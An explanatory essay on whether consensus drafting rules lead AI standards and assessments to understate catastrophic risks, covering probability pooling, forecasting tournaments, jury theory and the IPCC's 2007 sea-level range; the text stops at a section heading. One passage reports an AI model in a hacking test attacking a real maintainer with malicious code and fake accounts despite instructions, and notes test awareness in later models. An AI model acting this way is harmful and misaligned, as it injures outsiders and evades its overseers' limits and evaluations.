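# Do Consensus Drafting Rules Lead Standards and Assessments to Understate Catastrophic AI Risks?

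## What is consensus drafting, and what would count as discounting a catastrophic risk?

Consensus drafting means writing a document under a rule that all the participants, or a large majority of them, must accept the text. Engineers write technical standards this way, and scientists and governments use it for international assessments of subjects such as climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The finished text has unusual authority because few participants will disown it afterwards. Critics suspect that claims most drafters can live with survive this process, while claims that some of them find alarming or speculative may not. If they are right, the documents that governments consult about AI could be weakest on the outcomes that would do the most damage.

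The concern that consensus can understate extreme risks predates the AI documents. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by stressing consensus, had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that policymakers also needed to understand extreme possibilities "that consensus may exclude or downplay". The paper is a two-page commentary and did not measure this effect. Testing the same claim on AI documents first requires defining consensus drafting and what counts as discounting a catastrophic risk.

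### The documents and their force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, prefer this definition to a wider one that would include the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. Under the narrower definition, a document must be based on consensus to count as a standard.

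An assessment is a report in which experts judge the state of knowledge for policymakers. The best known come from the IPCC, whose member governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is a set of rules that one AI developer writes and publishes for handling severe risks from its most capable models, and no outside party has to agree to the wording.

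Standards are voluntary, but governments can give them legal effect by citing them in law. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a company that follows the relevant standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC is presumed to comply with the Act. Roberts and Ziosi note that many of those standards derive from ISO and IEC texts. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. So a sentence that an ISO committee deletes may be missing, years later, from the compliance checklist of a company that took no part in the drafting.

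An assessment is not binding, so its influence depends on its readers, and a minister is far more likely to read the summary than the chapters behind it. Oppenheimer and colleagues add that policymakers anchor on the numerical estimates in such reports. If the drafters discuss a severe outcome in a chapter but drop it from the summary, few policymakers will read about it.

### What consensus asks of a group

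Consensus means general agreement in which the group has addressed substantial objections. It does not require unanimity. Suppose twenty drafters consider a sentence warning that an AI system might resist being shut down. Fourteen want it, four do not mind and two object. A simple majority vote puts the sentence in. A unanimity rule keeps it out for as long as either objector holds firm. Under consensus, the chair has to find out what the two object to and the group has to answer them. It may bring better evidence, soften the wording, move the sentence somewhere less prominent, or decide that it has given the objection a fair hearing and go ahead. Much then depends on how stubborn the objectors are and how the chair reads the room. (ISO committees and those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE, back up this search for agreement with formal ballots that demand well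 over half the votes.)

If the numbers were reversed, with two drafters wanting the warning and eighteen preferring to leave it out, the eighteen could outvote the two under majority rule but would have to engage with them under consensus. Consensus therefore gives some protection to people who fear a disaster as well as to people who doubt it, and it is not obvious in advance which group gains more.

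### Tail risk and loss of control

A tail risk is an outcome that people think unlikely but that would be severe enough that it can account for most of the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose an AI system poses two risks over a decade. A routine failure has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people, which gives 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 expected deaths. A catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million, which gives 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths. The catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, but it accounts for about 92% of the expected deaths, so a document that treated the routine failure thoroughly and left out the catastrophe would omit most of the expected harm.

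The two risks are equal when the catastrophe has a probability of 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. Nobody can easily tell whether an event that has never occurred has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000, yet drafters need to know which is closer to decide which risk deserves the longer chapter. The calculation is also crude, because it treats ten million deaths as exactly ten thousand times as bad as a thousand and ignores whether a society could recover.

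The catastrophe of most concern in AI texts is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. In a July 2026 test, AI agents went beyond their instructions, but the episode falls short of this definition because people regained control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had set several AI models a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into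 accepting it. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Researchers disagree about how much the incident indicates about the likelihood of something worse, and the institute's follow-up work has not settled the question. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulator and added up to 16 statements to the model's working notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers let it resume the task, it kept attacking in every sample, and it did so in 3 of 25 even after they added a section telling it not to attack. In a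 wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, which makes the lower rates less reassuring. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two, and their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises.

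Reviews of the developers' own risk estimates leave a similar gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have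 vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A risk that is low because capabilities are limited may not stay low for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and sees no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

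Some researchers reject the label "low-probability". In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), takes a milder position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he says that most current models are pretty well aligned but future ones remain a serious worry. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because METR's "low" covers models that existed in July 2026, while Bensinger and colleagues are talking about a system that nobody has yet built. Drafters could truthfully report METR's low figure and never mention Bensinger and colleagues' conditional one. The argument about consensus depends on drafters disagreeing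 about the probability, whether or not it is small.

### Four forms of discounting

Drafters discount a risk when they give it less weight in a text than it would get under a stated yardstick. They can do this in four ways.

1. They omit the risk.
2. They name it without a magnitude. "Very unlikely" could cover both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. For the invented catastrophe above, that is the difference between 100,000 expected deaths and 100, or between more than a hundred times the routine failure and a ninth of it.
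3. They put it in a note instead of a requirement. An auditor checks a company against the requirements of a standard. A company can ignore a warning in a note and still claim that it conforms.
4. They postpone it, to the next edition, to a separate project or to "further research".

Any of these can be the right decision. A committee writing a standard on how to measure bias in hiring software has no reason to discuss loss of control. Postponement can also be defended. After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster-moving partner institutions. Their case study was fairness in language models, so the advice applies to loss of control only by analogy. It also depends on the partners taking up those questions. If they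 do not, a committee that sensibly waits for the science to mature still leaves the questions unaddressed.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a text gives a risk too little weight depends on what the text is compared with, and people who argue about consensus often have different comparisons in mind.

The most direct test of the rule is to compare the text with what its drafters believe. If the members of a panel privately put a risk at 5% on average and then sign a text that implies 1%, something in the process lowered the estimate. The comparison cannot show that 5% was correct, and it will miss any bias in the choice of members, since a panel of only sceptics would pass. The comparison is also hard to make. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on how standards come about, and for many institutions no record of who proposed a standard or took part in drafting it, let alone of what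 those people believed.

Anyone can compare a text with the underlying literature, and this reveals a panel whose members lean one way, but the literature may lean too. For loss of control, much of the relevant evidence is also held inside companies, so a text can be faithful to the published record and still be a poor guide to what insiders know. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

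Later events are the only yardstick that tests whether a text was right, but for rare disasters they take a long time to provide much evidence. A text might put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without one is about 99% if that estimate is right and about 90% if the true risk is 1 in 100. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. A single catastrophe would not refute that estimate either, since events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 do sometimes happen. For extinction, the yardstick is useless because nobody would be left to apply it. Lesser incidents like the July test are more frequent and can serve as partial evidence, provided that people agree on what kind of incidents they are.

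### What "systematic" demands

The claim at issue is that consensus drafting systematically understates catastrophic AI risks, so a single text that understates them is not enough to support it, since that might be an accident. The claim has two parts.

The errors must run in the same direction across cases. If agreement only introduced random errors, about half the texts would overstate the risk. Chance alone would make eight or more of ten independent texts understate it between 5% and 6% of the time, so finding that many would be fairly good evidence of discounting. But committees share members, and drafters copy definitions from one standard to the next, so ten documents may amount to three or four separate cases.

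The agreement rule must also have caused the understatement, which could have many other causes. The committee's remit may have excluded the subject. Most members may have thought loss of control far-fetched, in which case a majority vote would have produced the same text. The evidence may not have existed when drafting began, or there may have been so little of it that a careful author working alone would have written just as cautiously. To separate these causes, one needs an early draft that contained the risk, a later one that did not, and minutes showing that an objection led to the removal. Without those records, one can compare texts that similar people wrote on the same subject under different rules. The comparison is necessary because an organization writing alone can also treat a severe risk weakly. METR, for example, criticized the misalignment section of a document that Anthropic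 wrote by itself.

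## How can an agreement rule lower the weight given to a rare disaster?

An agreement rule can lower the weight given to a severe risk even when every drafter is honest and well informed. Suppose ten experts have to describe the chance that, within a decade, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Two put the chance at 10%, two at 1% and six at 0.1%. The group has no single estimate, so a critic who says the text understates what the experts think must first decide how to combine the ten numbers into one.

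### Three ways to pool ten opinions

The mean of the ten estimates is 2.26%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is about 0.40%. The median, or middle value, is 0.1%. The last two columns of the table show how each figure would change if the two most worried experts became much more worried, or if one sceptic became much more sceptical.

| Method | Pooled chance | Expected deaths | If the two highest estimates rise to 50% | If one sceptic drops to 1 in a billion |
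|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.26% | 226,000 | 10.26% | 2.25% |
| Geometric mean | 0.40% | 40,000 | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Median | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same ten opinions thus give expected death tolls that differ by a factor of almost 23. A precaution with a cost equivalent to 100,000 lives would be worth taking under the mean but not under the other two.

The mean is the right estimate for a reader who thinks that one of the ten experts is correct but has no idea which. For that reader, there is a two-in-ten chance that the risk is 10%, a two-in-ten chance that it is 1%, and a six-in-ten chance that it is 0.1%, so the overall probability is 2.26%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a smaller example in which one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The mean is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%. The drawback of the mean is that the most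 alarmed members can largely determine the result. In the ten-expert example, two experts supply 88% of the total, and a single member who said 10% would keep the group's estimate at 1% or above even if the other nine said zero. Members who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal in size to the step from 1% to 10%, so it suits estimates that differ by multiples. Applied to the chance of *no* catastrophe, it gives 97.66%, which adds up to only about 98% when combined with the result for catastrophe. Rescaling the two to total 100%, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, raises the risk slightly to 0.41%. On geopolitical questions with known answers, this method has produced better predictions than the mean or the median. But those questions were mostly about ordinary events, and when probabilities are very low,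 the lowest estimates can dominate the result, as the highest can dominate the mean. If one sceptic moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the group's figure falls to a quarter of what it was, and if one says zero, it falls to zero, whatever the other nine estimate.

This dispute has already affected estimates of AI risk. The forum analysis *Dissolving AI risk* put the chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at around 1.6%, using the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts, and acknowledged that the mean and the median were both higher. A critic objected that the geometric mean is the wrong tool for combining probabilities across different possible worlds. (In that case the median was not the lowest of the three, so the order in the table is a feature of these ten experts and not a law.)

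The median resists manipulation from both ends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. For tail risks, the same robustness is a serious drawback. The two worried experts could move from 10% to 90% and the median would stay at 0.1%. The median therefore leaves out how worried the minority is, which is the information that matters most if the minority is right.

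### What a 75% rule lets through

Now suppose the group can publish a sentence only if 75% of its members accept it, which means eight of the ten. Four experts accept "the chance is at least 1%" and six accept "the chance is below 1%". Neither sentence has enough support, so the group publishes nothing about whether the risk reaches 1%.

A simple majority would have published the reassuring sentence by six votes to four, so the stricter rule helped the worried minority by keeping it out. Whether the rule also led to an understatement of the risk depends on how readers interpret the omission.

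If the drafters of a technical standard cannot agree that developers must test whether a system resists shutdown, the standard will not require the test, and a company can skip it and still conform. When risks are added up, a missing estimate counts as zero. A ministry that totals the expected deaths from a list of AI hazards will enter 900 for the routine failure in the earlier example, find no figure for the catastrophe, and arrive at a total of 900. Even the six sceptics would have entered 10,000 for the catastrophe, so the published total is lower than every member of the group believes it should be, although nobody argued for a low number. Critics of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, which left out rapid ice loss, made a similar complaint.

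An agreement rule leans towards understatement because, under the common arrangement, everybody is free to carry on when no text is agreed. Reversing that default reverses the bias. Suppose a regulator bars a system from release until the same ten experts agree that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The proposal gets six votes and fails, so the system stays off the market, even though the experts, their beliefs and the threshold are unchanged.

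Careful wording can also break the deadlock, but in this group it favours a lower figure. Eight experts would support "the chance is *no more than* 1%", because the two at exactly 1% can join the six sceptics, and all ten would support "at least 0.1%". A chair who wants a publishable statement could therefore propose a range of 0.1% to 1%, and it would pass. That range fits the estimates of eight members, but it excludes the two whose estimates account for most of the expected harm, and its upper end is less than half the mean. Those two could object, but they would not have a veto under consensus.

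### Would more discussion close the gap?

In theory, ten rational experts should be able to talk until they agree. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that fully rational people who start with the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities cannot keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and the doubts about applying it, mainly that real people rarely start with the same priors.

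From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Hadshar's write-up, produced with the institute, participants went through four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. The institute offered money for persuading others. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

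The groups ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought when any embarrassing result would come only in the distant future. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

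The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of slow written threads, hasty notes and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said they had waited more than a week for feedback and forgotten the question by then. Another commenter noted that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

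A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls involving 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Some of this movement had causes outside the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give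 AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The two sides also did not expect events in the next few years to reduce their disagreement much. One of the best test questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

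These studies show that discussion can leave a wide disagreement almost intact, which is when an agreement rule matters most. They did not test the effect of such a rule, because nobody had to sign a joint text. The follow-up also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so a normal committee might converge more easily. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with opponents on other subjects, found more change. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said that it was complicated.

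Short-term results have not shown which group is more accurate either. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy and their views of long-term risk. A committee therefore could not use this record to decide which of its members to believe.

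The gap between experts and superforecasters seems to have narrowed more with time than through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, repeating a question from nine months earlier. Experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. However, the scale measures how much AI will matter and does not directly measure catastrophic risk.

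Forecasters also disagree because they have different futures in mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow until 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. Two drafters who agreed on both figures could still disagree about a sentence that gave only one.

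They might also agree on what to do. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study regarded their own estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Such a group could fail to agree on the probability and still pass a requirement for safety testing. How much an agreement rule lowers the weight given to a risk therefore depends partly on whether the chair calls a vote on its probability or on a precaution.

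### Pressures before anyone votes

Most sentences cut from a draft are removed before any ballot, partly because people reasonably demand more evidence for claims that surprise them. Suppose a laboratory test produces a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. An expert who initially put the probability of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 53%, while one who started at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the more sceptical expert can sincerely call the result too weak to include in the text.

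If the group then demands strong evidence for the warning and none for the reassurance, its text will lean towards reassurance. Members who fear being called alarmist may apply this double standard to themselves. A rule about what counts as evidence can have the same effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sceptical participants generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them. The concerned participants were readier to trust an argument with several steps. A committee that admits only demonstrated harms therefore sides with the sceptics before discussion starts. It may be right to do so, since long arguments often fail at one of their steps, but any demonstration of a catastrophe that has never happened can only be partial.

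Drafters also anticipate objections. One of the two experts who put the risk at 10% may expect a sentence about a 1% risk to get only four of the eight votes it needs, and work instead on something that will pass. Or the expert may propose "the risk is uncertain", which nobody will oppose. The minutes then record no dispute or deletion. The rule's influence is hard to detect by comparing early and late drafts, because the stronger warning was in neither.

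A committee can estimate routine failures from incident records, and that estimate then becomes the starting point for everything else. People often adjust too little from such anchors. The answer format can also greatly affect estimates of rare events. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. If the effect on a committee were even a thousandth as large, the answer format would matter more than most of the arguments.

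Finally, only one expert may know the decisive fact. Suppose that each of the ten experts has a 30% chance of bringing up any given fact they know. A fact known to all ten then has a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a probability of 30%. The problem is worse if that expert cannot speak freely, for example because the fact comes from a developer's confidential test results. Colleagues then see an unusually high estimate without the evidence for it, and may reasonably give it less weight. The same mechanism can also lead a group to overstate a risk, since the lone expert might equally have evidence that a system is safe.

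### What the theory of juries adds

Drafters who vote strategically may not vote for what they believe. In the best-known formal treatment, *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled jurors who each receive a private, imperfect impression of whether the defendant is guilty. The jurors all want the correct verdict and vote without talking first.

Suppose each of twelve jurors forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, and all of them regard convicting an innocent defendant as just as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Before the trial, guilt and innocence are equally likely. If seven votes are enough to convict, no juror can do better than to vote honestly. The jury then convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquits 1.9% of guilty ones.

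If conviction instead requires all twelve votes, a juror who privately leans towards innocence reasons that this vote matters only if the other eleven have voted to convict, in which case the private doubt is probably a mistake. The others know this too and discount one another's votes accordingly. In the model's equilibrium, a doubting juror votes to convict about 81% of the time. The jury convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones, so the rule that people think protects the innocent makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that, as the jury grows, the chance of error shrinks to zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

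If a drafting group's decision to include a warning is treated like a jury's decision to convict, unanimity would leave out 37% of the warranted warnings and let in 14% of the unwarranted ones. Omission is the more frequent error under these assumptions, but the model does not support the claim that unanimity only suppresses warnings.

The jury theorem also fits standards committees only loosely. Most committees need a large majority rather than unanimity, so the theorem's special result for unanimity doesn't apply to them. Drafters also talk for months before they vote and can amend the sentence, while jurors can only choose between two verdicts. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, by Peter Coughlan, added communication and the possibility of a mistrial to models of this type and found that honest voting can then make sense under unanimity. Feddersen, however, said in an interview for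 *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity appeared to encourage discussion less than some people had supposed.

The difference in motives may matter more than the other differences. Jurors in the model share a goal and differ only in what they have seen, whereas a drafter may work for a company that would have to pay for the test in question. The model still gives a reason for caution about unanimous texts, which under a strict rule can be a poor guide to what the people who signed them privately thought.

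### Pressures in the other direction

Agreement rules can also add alarming claims to a text. Suppose the ten experts form five pairs, and each pair cares a great deal about a different risk, such as loss of control or biased hiring software. Each expert gains five points if the text mentions their own risk and loses one point for every other risk it mentions, because each makes the text longer. Each risk would get only two votes on its own and fail, but a package of all five gives every expert a net gain of 5 − 4 = 1 point, so all ten vote for it.

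This kind of trading lets a chair reach agreement easily and keeps a minority's worry from being left out. It may even overstate the worry, if two people hold it and the other eight privately find it absurd. But the trade only gets each risk mentioned. It gives nobody a reason to say which of the five risks is the largest, and a dispute over ranking could undo it. The result is likely to be a list that gives a possible catastrophe one line, the same as a routine failure, with no indication of its magnitude.

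Group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further after discussion in the direction most of its members already favoured, can raise or lower a group's estimate. In the original group of ten, the six sceptics might persuade the two experts at 1% to come down to 0.5%. "Below 1%" would then pass with eight supporters, and the 75% rule would no longer protect the minority. If the group instead had six experts at 10%, two at 1% and two at 0.1%, "at least 1%" would have eight supporters before any discussion, and discussion could then raise the group's estimate further.

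The 2023 study did not find polarisation. The two groups' medians moved slightly towards each other, but the study had deliberately balanced the two sides. Participants expected to be influenced by people they trusted. In both groups, whether their peers would change their minds was one of the most informative questions about participants' own future beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this probably reflected respect for the peers' information more than social pressure, though it could not separate the two. Either way, whoever picks the members of a drafting group can strongly influence which way the group will drift, even before the agreement rule applies.

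## What happened when the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its 2007 sea-level range?

In February 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by the end of the century. The top of the range had fallen from 0.88 m in the 2001 report, even though glaciologists had grown more worried about the polar ice sheets. Critics blamed the drive for consensus, and the report's authors rejected the charge in print. Few disputes of this kind have as much evidence available, including a draft from before the final negotiation, interviews with the authors and almost two decades of later measurements.

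### Four options for an unreliable model

An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at the surface, which modellers can calculate reasonably well, or by flowing faster into the sea, which in 2007 they could not. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m. The IPCC judged in 2001 that it would stay stable until 2100. Then, in early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up. The glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the floating shelf had been holding them back. According to the extracts from Oppenheimer and colleagues' article in Grist, ice-sheet models captured neither the rapid collapse nor the shelf's effect on the glaciers.

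Parts of West Antarctica were also changing much faster than in the simulations. Some experts dismissed this as a decade of noise in a system that changes over millennia, but many others revised their views. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, a paper that argues more generally that scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate, reconstruct four options that the IPCC authors then had:

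1. They could use the existing models and attach warnings about their limits. They decided against this, and kept the models' unreliable part, changes in ice flow, out of the numbers.
2. They could estimate the ice-sheet contribution by several simpler methods and publish all the results, with comments on how credible each was. They considered this but turned it down, partly because the literature was only emerging and had not yet passed peer review.
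3. They could publish what they were able to calculate and call it a probable lower bound. They considered this too.
4. They could publish what they were able to calculate, add a small allowance for ice flow at its recent rate, and make no forecast of how the flow might change. They chose this one.

Presenting the projections as a lower bound would have changed little more than a label. The label would not have been strictly accurate, because the recent acceleration in ice flow might have died away. In the underlying chapter, the IPCC calculated that this would reduce the projected rise by 0.02 m. It also calculated that if ice flow increased in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m. It stressed that it could not say how likely either case was. Since the possible error was 0.02 m in one direction and 0.2 m or more in the other, "at least" would have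 misled readers less than a figure that looked like a maximum.

### What the 0.59 m contained

The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, who attended the final negotiation as a member of the German delegation, broke the number down on the blog RealClimate (2007). For the scenario with the most warming, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warmer seawater and 12 cm from glaciers outside the two great ice sheets. Changes at the ice sheets' surfaces subtracted 3 cm, because the models had Antarctica gaining more snow than Greenland lost. The allowance for ice flow added 3 cm. Greenland and Antarctica therefore contributed a net zero to the total of 40 cm.

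The approved summary of the IPCC (2007) report did warn readers about the omission. The heading of the table's sea-level column reads "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below the table gives a possible extra 0.1 to 0.2 m, adds that "larger values cannot be excluded", and later says there was "no consensus" on the magnitude of the missing processes. The summary therefore disclosed the risk, but it gave only a partial magnitude and put that in the text, while the numbers that people would quote were in the table.

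### Why the top of the range fell

Most of the drop from 0.88 m to 0.59 m came from changes in what the authors counted. RealClimate sets out the steps:

- The 2001 figure included 18 cm for uncertainty about ice on land. Without that, it falls from 88 to 70 cm.
- The 2001 projections ran to 2100 and the 2007 ones to the 2090s. Stopping five years earlier brings 70 cm down to 65.
- The 2001 range was a 95% interval and the 2007 range a narrower 90% one. Matching them takes off another 3 cm, which leaves 62.

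Better science and some smaller technical differences explain only the remaining 3 cm or so. IPCC authors told delegates that the new models gave slightly higher central estimates than the old ones when reported in a comparable way. The 2001 authors' 18 cm included an allowance for changes in ice flow in Greenland but none for Antarctica, where they considered a collapse very unlikely. By 2007 their successors realized they knew less about the ice than previously thought. They thought the ice-flow uncertainty was too large for a small allowance to cover, so they took it out of the range, which made the published range narrower.

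A footnote in the summary explains that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties the same way. But journalists reported a cut from 88 cm, some to 59 cm and others to 43 cm.

The table also paired sea-level figures with temperature projections that assumed more warming. The temperature projections went up to 6.4°C because they included the extra warming expected as land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide. The sea-level figures excluded that effect and corresponded to at most 5.2°C. Rahmstorf roughly estimated that warming of 6.4°C would add about 15 cm to the top of the sea-level range.

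### What changed in the final negotiation

Line-by-line approval by governments is the IPCC's strictest test of agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007) lists 311 participants at the four-day session in Paris, and a presentation from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR) in the United States reports that 113 governments approved the text. If requiring many parties to agree weakens warnings, the effect should be visible in this case.

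In *Draft Summary for Policymakers*, the text that went to Paris, Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2006) gave a central estimate for each scenario and a top range of 0.28 to 0.58 m. They wrote that the projections were "smaller than given in the TAR", the 2001 report, mainly because of better estimates of how much heat the ocean absorbs. But they also wrote that the ranges left out uncertainty about ice flow, and that this could add 10 to 25% to the central estimate, which is 4 to 11 cm in the hottest scenario.

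The approved text is more worrying than the draft in several places. It omits the statement that projections had become smaller, notes the exclusion of rapid ice loss in the column heading, puts the possible addition at 10 to 20 cm, and adds a sentence about larger values. The draft already included the admission that there was "no consensus" on the magnitude, so governments did not force it on the scientists. We cannot tell from the two texts who asked for each change, and the authors may have made some of them in response to written comments. Still, the warning about ice was stronger after the most demanding round of agreement than before it.

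Two German proposals failed in the same session. The delegation wanted to remove the ice-flow allowance from the table so that readers could see exactly what the table covered, which would have lowered the numbers slightly. Rahmstorf recalls that the proposal found no support, and that one reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the figures quickly. He and his colleagues also tried "in vain" to have the summary mention that the models underestimated recent sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year from 1961 to 2003 against a measured 1.8 mm. The underlying chapter acknowledged a gap of this kind and said it "may imply an underestimate in projections", but the summary left out that warning. This is the clearest loss between the chapter and the approved text, although there is no public account of who opposed including it or why.

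### The argument in *Science*

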